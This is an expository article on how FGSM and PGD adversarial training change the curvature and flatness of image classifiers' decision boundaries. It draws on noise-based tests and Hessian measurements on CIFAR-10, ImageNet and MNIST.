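# How FGSM and PGD adversarial training change the shape of neural network decision boundaries

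## Decision boundaries, attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a neural network to be harder to fool. For an image classifier, an attack slightly alters each training picture to raise the network's error, and the network learns to give the altered picture its original label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described an early version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still calls adversarial training the most reliable known defense against such attacks, requiring roughly ten times the computation of ordinary training when the attack takes many steps.

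A network that withstands small changes to its inputs must have its decision boundary, the surface that separates its classes, in a different place from a network that does not. The boundary may also have a different shape, either flatter or more curved. Describing that shape exactly requires a few definitions.

### Classifiers, boundaries and errors

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes one score for each class. It labels x with the class that has the highest score. Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so an image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the network computes ten scores for it.

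Training also needs a loss, a number ℓ(x, y) that measures how badly the network did on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A function called softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

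The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. For neighboring classes i and j, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the difference between the two scores as F(z) = fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z). The boundary between the classes is the surface F(z) = 0, and the gradient ∇F, the direction in which F rises fastest, is perpendicular to it.

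The error set around an image contains all the nearby inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. Nobody has labeled these altered images, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the common assumption that they keep the label of the original. The distance from the image to the nearest point of the error set is the smallest change an attacker needs to cause an error.

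In two dimensions, a picture of a cat can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the decision boundary as a line across the sheet above it. The network labels everything below the line "cat" and everything above it "dog", so the region above the line is the error set. If the line is straight, the error set is a half-plane, and the nearest error lies on the perpendicular from the dot to the line. If the line sags toward the dot on either side, the nearest error may lie off to the left or right. Ford and colleagues drew such pictures for real networks by picking three points in image space and coloring the plane through them according to the network's labels. These slices are useful but show only two of the 3,072 dimensions, and a boundary that looks straight in one slice can bend in another.

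### The attacks and what they cost

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. The standard one for this subject lets the attacker add a perturbation δ to the image as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε:

Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

The perturbation radius ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In two dimensions, Δ is a square centered on the input. For CIFAR-10 images, it is a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners, each at a straight-line distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, from the center. That distance is about 55 times the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

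The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from replacing the loss by a straight-line approximation, ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Maximizing gᵀδ over the box is easy because each pixel can be settled separately: push it up by ε if its entry in g is positive, and down by ε if the entry is negative. The result is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y)).

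Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. That sum has thousands of terms, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and takes a fresh gradient each time:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε)

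The clipping moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their CIFAR-10 networks using seven PGD steps of size 2/255, starting from a random point in the box of radius 8/255 around each image.

FGSM with a random start sits between the two. It draws a random shift η, with each pixel uniform between −ε and ε, and takes its one gradient at the shifted image:

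δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

When FGSM starts from zero perturbation, it computes that gradient at the clean image. All these attacks also keep pixel values within the valid range, a step the formulas omit.

Most of the computation in an attack goes into gradients, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Drawing random numbers takes almost no computation, so FGSM takes about the same amount with or without a random start.

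| Training method | Where the attack's first gradient is taken | Gradient computations per weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no attack | 1 |
| FGSM, zero start | clean image | 2 |
| FGSM, random start | randomly shifted image | 2 |
| PGD with N steps | clean or shifted image | N + 1 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. By this count, an epoch of FGSM training takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) put it in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, and an epoch of seven-step PGD training takes as much as eight. The attacks used in testing can be more intensive than those used in training. To measure robustness, Wong and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps from each of ten random starts, which takes 500 gradients per image.

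Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack can miss errors within that radius. Sometimes an attack misses nearby errors because the network's gradients don't lead to them, which is called gradient masking.

### Training as a minimum of maxima

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem. With θ for the network's weights and an average over the training images and labels (x, y), the aim is

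min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation in the box for a given image and weights, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that minimize the resulting loss. In practice, the two steps alternate. The attack alters a batch of images using the network's current weights, training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, and the attack on the next batch uses the new weights. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula, so only the methods for solving it efficiently have changed in nine years.

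It is not obvious that this alternation works. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, shows that for smooth functions, following the gradient at the true inner maximum lowers the outer objective. Neural networks violate its assumptions because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that finding the optimal perturbation is an NP-hard problem, so an exact maximum should not be expected in general. The case for PGD is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different local maxima with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient method can do, but it does not exclude an isolated point with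 much higher loss that gradients never lead to.

FGSM's formula is the exact answer to a simplified problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that FGSM is guaranteed to find the inner maximum if the gradient of the loss is constant throughout the box, meaning that the loss is linear there. Linearity is not strictly necessary, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, whose loss is curved but always rises along the same direction. Deep networks are not guaranteed to meet either condition. Where the gradient changes direction inside the box, one long step can miss the worst point, and training then lowers the loss somewhere less harmful. In some runs this ends in catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero while the network still resists FGSM.

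How well a one-step attack works depends on the shape of the loss within the allowed perturbations, and training on the attack's examples changes that shape. Much of the research on one-step training is about this interaction.

### What "flat" can mean

Papers on robustness use the word "flat" for different things, and it is easy to carry a result from one to another by accident.

A decision boundary is flat near an image if it lies close to a plane there. This flatness depends only on where the labels change, not on anything else about the scores.

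A loss is called flat, meaning it has small input curvature, if its gradient changes little as the input moves. The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, measures this curvature. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 rows and columns, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along particular directions in image space. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues observe in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that if all the eigenvalues were zero, the loss would be locally linear and the decision surface flat. The word "flat" can mislead when applied to the loss, since a loss with no curvature can still have a steep slope.

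The third usage of "flat" concerns the network's weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, ask whether perturbing the weights changes the loss on attacked images much. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) also study flat minima in this sense in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. This is a separate subject from the shape of the decision boundary. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that adding the same vector to every row of a network's last layer can make one measure of weight flatness arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Because the boundary stays the same, that measure does not describe it. Below, "flat" always refers to the input space.

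There is a technical catch in speaking of curvature at all. Most of these networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear: its scores are exactly linear within small regions and change slope abruptly between them. Taken literally, the Hessian of a score is zero almost everywhere, and the boundary is a patchwork of flat facets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance h apart:

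Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

This measures how much the slope changes over a neighborhood of size h, which is also the scale that matters to an attacker. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) likewise points out that the curvatures researchers report for the boundary are those of a smooth approximation of it. Two studies that use different values of h can therefore correctly report different curvatures for the same network.

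### From the curvature of the scores to the curvature of the boundary

Take a point z on the boundary, where F(z) = 0, and a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary there. The curvature of the boundary in that direction is

|vᵀ∇²F(z) v| / ‖∇F(z)‖.

To derive the formula, suppose we move a distance t along v. Because v is tangent to the boundary, F does not change to first order, but it changes by ½t² · vᵀ∇²F v to second order. To return to the boundary, we must move perpendicular to it far enough to cancel this change. F changes at rate ‖∇F‖ in that direction, so the distance needed is (½t² · vᵀ∇²F v) / ‖∇F‖. The boundary therefore departs from its tangent plane like a parabola, by half the curvature times t². Fawzi and colleagues use the formula without the absolute value, so the sign shows which way the boundary bends. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through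 transient chaos* (2016) contains the same expression.

Dividing by ‖∇F‖ keeps the scale of F from affecting the measured curvature of the boundary. If a training method shrank every score to a tenth of its size, the second derivatives of F and its gradient would both fall tenfold. Judged by its second derivatives alone, the function would look much flatter, even though the boundary had not moved.

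With two classes and cross-entropy, the loss for an image of class i is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). This depends only on F, so the decision boundary is also a contour of the loss, at the value log 2. The second derivative of the loss has one term proportional to ∇²F and another that acts only along ∇F. The second term is zero for a direction v that runs along the boundary. At the boundary, the curvature of the loss along v, divided by the size of the loss gradient, therefore equals the boundary curvature given above.

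Published measurements rarely meet those conditions. Researchers usually compute the Hessian of the loss at the image, not at the boundary, and often report its eigenvalues without dividing by the gradient. With ten classes, the loss also depends on more than one score difference. Sun (2026), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, notes that most work uses the curvature of the loss or the scores in place of the boundary's because it is easier to compute. These curvatures can differ. In logistic regression, for example, the boundary is a plane, but the loss is curved in the direction that crosses it. A fall in input curvature is good evidence for a flatter boundary, but a direct measurement of the boundary is better where one exists.

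Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary for two networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. At the boundary points closest to 1,000 images, the great majority of curvatures were approximately zero, and the boundary curved strongly in only a few directions. If adversarial training flattens the boundary, it must do so mainly in those few directions, which a slice of image space along a random direction will tend to miss.

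### Why a bend brings errors closer

Put the image at the origin of the sheet of paper and let the boundary be the curve

y = 1 − kx²/2,

with all the errors above it. At the point straight ahead, (0, 1), the formula gives a curvature of exactly k. Whatever the value of k, the distance straight ahead is 1.

With k = 0 the boundary is a straight line, and the nearest error is straight ahead at distance 1. With k = 4 the boundary is the curve y = 1 − 2x², which drops steeply on both sides. The squared distance from the origin to a point on it is x² + (1 − 2x²)², which is smallest at x² = 0.375. There, y = 0.25 and the distance is √0.4375, or about 0.66. The nearest error is therefore about a third closer than with k = 0, and it lies off to the side.

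If the boundary bends toward the image, the point straight ahead remains the closest for k up to 1. For larger k, other points are closer, and the shortest distance is √(2k − 1)/k. The point straight ahead also remains the closest when the boundary bends away from the image, however sharp the bend.

The square of allowed perturbations makes the effect larger, because its corners extend toward the parts of the boundary that bend down. The square first touches the boundary at ε = 1 when k = 0, but a corner touches it at ε = 0.5 when k = 4. With k = 4 and ε = 0.7, FGSM moves from the clean image at the origin to (0, 0.7), because the gradient at the origin points straight up. The label there is still correct, so the attack misses the error at the corner (0.7, 0.7). If the attack starts at a slightly shifted point such as (0.1, −0.2), the gradient also has a horizontal component, and the same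 step, clipped to the square, reaches an error at (0.7, 0.5). The horizontal component is zero at the origin because the example is symmetric. Real gradients are seldom exactly zero in any pixel, so FGSM is more likely to fail by stepping toward the wrong corner.

Curvature can also bring the boundary closer along the gradient direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic and bound the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Suppose the gradient has length 1, points along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss must rise by 1 before the label changes. The smallest such perturbation then has length 1 if the curvature is zero and 0.5 if it is 4.

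Both comparisons hold something fixed, either the distance straight ahead to the boundary or the gradient. Without that condition, flatness is little guarantee of robustness, because a flat boundary can be very close to the inputs. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had a perfectly flat boundary and an error rate of 1.6%, but its error rate rose to 99% under FGSM at a radius of 0.25.

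### What to expect from training

Theory alone does not determine which way adversarial training should push the boundary. Mądry and colleagues drew a set of points that a straight line separates, then put a square around each one. The line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that goes around all of them has to be considerably more complicated. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) tested this idea in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. They looked for points close to a CIFAR-10 image that are blends of images from another class. Keeping the original label at these points requires a bent boundary. In one pair of networks, the robust one kept the label at 93% of these points and the ordinary one at 52%. They concluded that robust networks learn more complex boundaries, measuring complexity by the number of linear segments.

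Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, give a reason to expect adversarial training to flatten decision boundaries. For two classes, adversarial training is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary error rate plus ε times a kind of perimeter of the decision boundary. The perimeter term counts correctly classified data within ε of the wrong side. For small ε, it approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies along it, and penalizing length straightens curves. For a modified version of the training, they prove that as ε shrinks the boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow, in which sharper bends retract faster and the boundary also drifts toward regions with less data. The proof covers idealized classifiers that can take any shape and depends on the modification, so it supports looking for flattening in real networks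 more than it predicts how much there will be.

The two expectations are compatible, because a boundary can take more turns across the whole of image space and still be flatter within reach of each image, which is the only part an attacker can use. Measurements are needed to show whether adversarial training flattens that part and, if so, whether FGSM and PGD have the same effect, given that FGSM uses a single gradient and PGD can follow a bend. The random start adds no gradient computations to FGSM, so any difference it makes to the boundary must come from where the attack takes its one gradient and where the step ends.

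## Testing flatness with random noise

One way to test flatness without second derivatives is to add random noise to an image many times, count how often the classifier mislabels the noisy copies, and compare that error rate with the distance from the image to the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, either number determines the other. Ford and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 for networks trained on clean images, noisy images or adversarial examples. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples are closer to ordinary images than the networks' error rates in noise would suggest.

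### The error rate of a flat boundary

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of the image's n values. If the boundary near an image is a plane at distance d, the error set is the half-space beyond that plane.

Only the part of the noise that points toward the plane matters. Let u be the direction of length one that runs from the image straight to the plane. The noise z causes an error exactly when uᵀz is larger than d. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal, and because u has length one, uᵀz has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The error rate is therefore

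μ = P(uᵀz > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for error rates below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. An attacker can therefore fool the network with a change about 24 times smaller than the random noise that fools it 1% of the time. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the error. High-dimensional noise is long because it has many components, but it typically moves the image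 only about 0.1 toward or away from the plane.

### How much curvature the formula tolerates

Real boundaries curve, so it matters how far they can bend before this relation fails. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already studied a version of this question in *Robustness of classifiers* by moving away from an image in one random direction until the label changed. If the boundary is flat, the distance required is of the order of √n times r, where r is the distance to the nearest error, because a random direction points only slightly toward the boundary.

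They proved that the same scaling holds for a curved boundary if its curvature κ is small enough. They fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary from either side, and define κ as the inverse of the smallest radius. For a single random direction, κr must be below roughly 0.2/n, which is about 0.000065 for CIFAR-10.

The condition is strict because random noise must be large to reach the boundary. A boundary with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about ½κt² over a distance t along the plane. Noise that reaches the boundary has length about √n · r, almost all of it along the plane, so the departure is about ½κnr². This is small compared with r only if κr is well below 2/n. Curvature too slight to affect an attacker who stays close to the image can therefore have a large effect on where random noise crosses the boundary.

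The condition is looser if an attacker can search for the smallest successful change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The predicted distance is then √(n/m) · r, and the permitted curvature rises in proportion to m. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four ordinary networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the subspace had 1% of the full number of dimensions, the predicted distance was 10r, and the measured averages were 4% to 10% above it. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where the regions of three classes met. The experiment did not cover m = 1, a single random direction, where the condition is strictest, and the curvature κ was too difficult to estimate. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the theory to Gaussian noise, again for boundaries that are approximately flat near the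 image.

### Distances from clean images

Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean images, one on Gaussian noise and one on adversarial examples. For noise training, they added fresh noise to each image, with a new σ between 0 and 0.4 each time. They also tested two networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one trained with noise and one without. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one.

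For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away for every image, and for most images the measured distance was close to that.

Both noise training and adversarial training increased σ and the distance on average. Noise training increased σ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The network trained on clean images was already close to the line, and both kinds of training mostly moved the networks along it. This is good evidence that the boundary moved away from the images, but not that it became flatter.

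The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. A boundary that curves around the image would produce this pattern. Noise can cross such a boundary in many directions, so each part must be farther away than a flat boundary would be to keep the total error rate at 1%. In the extreme case, the boundary is a sphere centered on the image. At σ = 0.1, a sphere that contains 99% of the noisy copies has a radius of about 5.71, while a plane with the same error rate is at distance 0.23. The earlier example on the sheet of paper kept the distance straight ahead fixed, so bending the boundary toward the image brought errors closer. Here, the comparison is between boundaries with the same error rate in noise.

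Images could also lie above the line because PGD missed the nearest error and found a more distant one, so curvature is not the only possible explanation.

For individual images, the nearest error can also be closer than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.08 changed the label of one ImageNet photograph to "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD was allowed to target any class, it found a different error at distance 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

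### Distances from noisy images

A second experiment measured the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies instead of from the clean image. This distance has an upper limit that holds for an error set of any shape, given by a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a share μ of the noisy copies falls in the error set, and μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

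The right-hand side is the same expression as before, and a half-space reaches it exactly.

The name comes from an older problem about the plane, where a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version, the fixed quantity is the probability that a noisy copy lands in the set. Suppose σ = 1, and enlarge the error set by adding every point within a distance t of it. The theorem in its usual form states that the enlarged set has a probability of at least

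Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t).

The median distance is the t at which this probability reaches one half, which is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ) because Φ(0) = ½. Enlarging a half-space by t moves its boundary forward by t, so its probability equals the expression above and grows as slowly as the theorem allows. Other shapes have more boundary for the same probability and grow faster. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) credits Ehrhard with proving that, among sufficiently regular sets, only half-spaces have the smallest possible boundary. It also proves that a set whose boundary is close to the minimum must be close to a half-space. Two sets are close in this sense if they differ only in a region that noise rarely reaches, so the set can still have small pockets and thin spikes.

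Calculating both distances for simple shapes is the easiest way to see how the two experiments differ. Each error set below contains 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1.

| Shape of the error set | Distance from the clean image | Median distance from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Everything outside a sphere around the image | 5.71 | 0.17 |

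The median distance from a noisy copy is limited to about 0.23, even when the distance from the clean image is much larger. Even the sphere reaches about 70% of this limit, so the result is weak evidence of flatness unless a network comes very close to the limit.

Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD, and took the median distance, which required 200,000 gradient computations per image. They describe all five networks, including those trained only on clean images, as "already close to optimal". On CIFAR-10, they attribute the gains from adversarial training mainly to lower error rates in noise. As in the first experiment, the limit moved outward and the network stayed near it.

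These results probably make the boundaries look somewhat flatter than they are. If PGD misses the nearest error, the measured distance is too large and the network appears closer to the limit. Also, at σ = 0.1 the noisy copies are typically 5.54 away from the original image, more than three times as far as the corners of the usual attack box with radius 8/255. A boundary could be nearly flat at that scale and still have bends close to the image that matter to an attacker.

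### The network came from PGD training

Ford and colleagues tested only one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues had released. It was trained with seven-step PGD from a random start. The network correctly labeled 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255.

No network in the comparison was trained with FGSM, so the results do not show how FGSM training affects the boundary. In *Heating up decision boundaries*, Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) later used simulated Brownian motion to detect finer bends in the boundaries of networks trained with FGSM, PGD and noise.

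Ford and colleagues' networks were near the isoperimetric limit both after defensive training and after training on clean images. Georgiev and colleagues describe this work as having shown that defensive training brings boundaries up to the limit, which leaves out the result for clean images.

### Why noise training helps less against attacks

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed using noise as a defense, partly because drawing random numbers takes far less computation than generating adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues found that noise improves robustness to small attacks, but less than adversarial training does.

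The half-space formula suggests a reason. If training lowers the error rate at noise level σ from 1% to 0.1%, the distance to a flat boundary rises only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, or about a third. As errors become rarer, random sampling produces fewer examples that could push the boundary farther away, whereas an attack searches for them directly. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

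Training fell far short of such rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 labeled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, an error rate that high means the nearest error is within about 0.31 of the image.

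The benefits also depended on the kind of corruption. Averaged over five levels of severity, accuracy under speckle noise was 63% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 82% for the adversarially trained one and 91% for one trained on noise up to σ = 0.1. When the images lost contrast, the order reversed, with accuracies of 92%, 77% and 59%. A change in contrast shifts many pixels in a coordinated way, which independent noise almost never does, so a boundary can be far away in most random directions and still be close in the direction of a contrast change.

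### An exception on MNIST

The link between noise and attacks did not hold on MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network with 40-step PGD at a radius of 0.3, and it was highly robust to attacks of that size. But Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%.

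The network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold between the two removes any small change. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit on each pixel, and at σ = 0.3 it changes about a third of them by more than 0.3. Some of these changes cross the threshold and change the network's prediction. The boundary is probably closer to a box around the image than to a plane, because the network was trained to resist every change inside a box. Ford and colleagues treat the network as violating the linear assumption.

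### Noise as a check for masked gradients

Random noise can also help check whether a defense works, because noise doesn't depend on gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses, including JPEG compression, random resizing and a method that removes noise from the input. Earlier work had shown that these defenses stopped attacks only through gradient masking. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, but training a network on noise did.

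The isoperimetric inequality explains part of the connection. For a network near the limit, a defense can't move errors much farther from typical noisy images without lowering the error rate in noise. If an attack suddenly fails but the noise error rate has not changed, the cause may be a flaw in the attack. This is only a warning sign, because the inequality limits only the distance from noisy images to errors. The MNIST network was robust around clean images despite doing badly in noise.

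### Later tests of the connection

Later work supports the finding that adversarial training usually makes networks more robust to random noise. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods, describes better resistance to random perturbations as a "free by-product" of adversarial training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) compared Gaussian noise training with adversarial training that limited the straight-line length of the perturbation. Adversarial training improved accuracy on every type of corruption, including those where Ford and colleagues had found losses. Noise training again greatly improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on the weather and digital corruptions.

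The evidence that noise training helps against attacks is weaker. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and trained a small network on each. They report that training with even large random noise did not significantly reduce the share of images on which an attack could fool the network, and caused a large drop in accuracy. Ford and colleagues had found a moderate improvement in robustness, and on ImageNet their noise training lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%. The two studies used different networks, tasks and measures. The share of images with any successful attack may barely change even if the errors move somewhat farther from the images.

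Sutton and colleagues also tested how often random noise causes errors on images where an attack succeeds. In the typical two-class problem, an attack could fool the model on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. When the limit was twice that length, at least one perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of the images. The share was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

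They compare these results with a theorem for a flat boundary. If the boundary is a plane at distance ε, a random point in a ball of radius δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and δ = 10ε, this chance is about one in ten million. With 2,000 tries per image, noise should find an error for at most one image in 5,000, but it found one for 41% of them. Noise detected errors poorly, as Sutton and colleagues conclude, but it found far more than it would have against a plane at the measured distance.

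The boundary may curve around the image, which would give noise more directions in which to cross it. Alternatively, the attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary, since it searched along only one direction for each image and could easily have missed a closer misclassified point. By the half-space formula, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.6 would account for the 41% even if the boundary were completely flat. The result therefore doesn't settle whether these boundaries were curved, and it shows how sensitive noise tests are to errors in the measured distance.

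*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) used noise whose correlations follow how a network's internal activations change when its input is altered. This noise gave the best robustness at larger attack radii, and it worked almost as well when the alterations were Gaussian noise as when they were adversarial. Correlated noise can put more of its magnitude into directions the network is sensitive to, whereas independent noise spreads evenly over thousands of directions, most of which have little effect on the label.

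## Measuring curvature before and after adversarial training

Noise tests infer the shape of a boundary from error rates and distances, so an attack that misses the nearest error can make a flat boundary look curved. In a study posted in 2018 and published in 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature more directly, by computing second derivatives of a network's loss before and after training it on adversarial examples. They then trained other networks to have small second derivatives, to test whether low curvature would make them robust.

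### Twenty epochs of fine-tuning

They started with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. They did the same for ten epochs with a network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Fine-tuning a trained network makes it easier to attribute a change in shape to the adversarial examples than training one from scratch does.

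The fine-tuning used DeepFool rather than FGSM or PGD. DeepFool replaces the class scores with straight-line approximations, moves the image to the nearest boundary of this simplified classifier, and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. It therefore approximates the smallest change that causes an error, whereas FGSM and PGD are designed to raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed radius. The experiment can show that training on adversarial examples lowers curvature, but not whether FGSM and PGD differ in this respect.

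The researchers first drew slices of image space through a test image, with one axis perpendicular to the decision boundary and the other in a random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundary was farther from the image and visibly flatter. The study's numerical measurements are of the loss, so these pictures are its only direct view of the boundary, and a random second axis tends to miss the few directions in which a boundary bends most.

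### The curvature profile

The curvature profile of a CIFAR-10 image is the list of its input Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues, sorted by size. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λt² to the change in loss due to the slope alone.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the exact Hessian of its loss at almost any point reflects only the softmax and the logarithm in the loss. With ten classes, that Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance apart, which also captures the bends where the network's linear pieces meet. This method avoids computing the Hessian's roughly nine million entries, because each product of the Hessian with a direction takes only one additional gradient.

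Before fine-tuning, the curvature profile averaged over 100 random test images had a few large eigenvalues, and most of the others were close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It attributes the networks' resistance to random noise to the many eigenvalues near zero. If ten eigenvalues equal 4 and the other 3,062 equal zero, the average curvature in a random direction is 40/3072, or about 0.013. That is about 300 times less than the curvature an attacker meets along one of the ten curved directions.

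Fine-tuning also changed which direction was most curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the loss gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Averaged over 1,000 test images, it rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

This change matters for the boundary because only curvature along the boundary bends it. A cosine of 0.43 means the most curved direction ran mostly sideways to the gradient before fine-tuning, whereas afterward it ran mostly along the gradient. This suggests that fine-tuning removed much of the sideways curvature, the kind that bends boundaries, although the measurements were made at the images, not at the boundary.

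### Why simple attacks catch up

The researchers also used DeepFool to attack the CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, half the usual limit.

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 37.8 percentage points more than one step of FGSM before fine-tuning, but by only 4.1 points more afterwards. If the gradient were constant throughout the box, both attacks would end at the same corner and lower accuracy equally. The small difference after fine-tuning therefore suggests that the loss had become nearly linear within the box.

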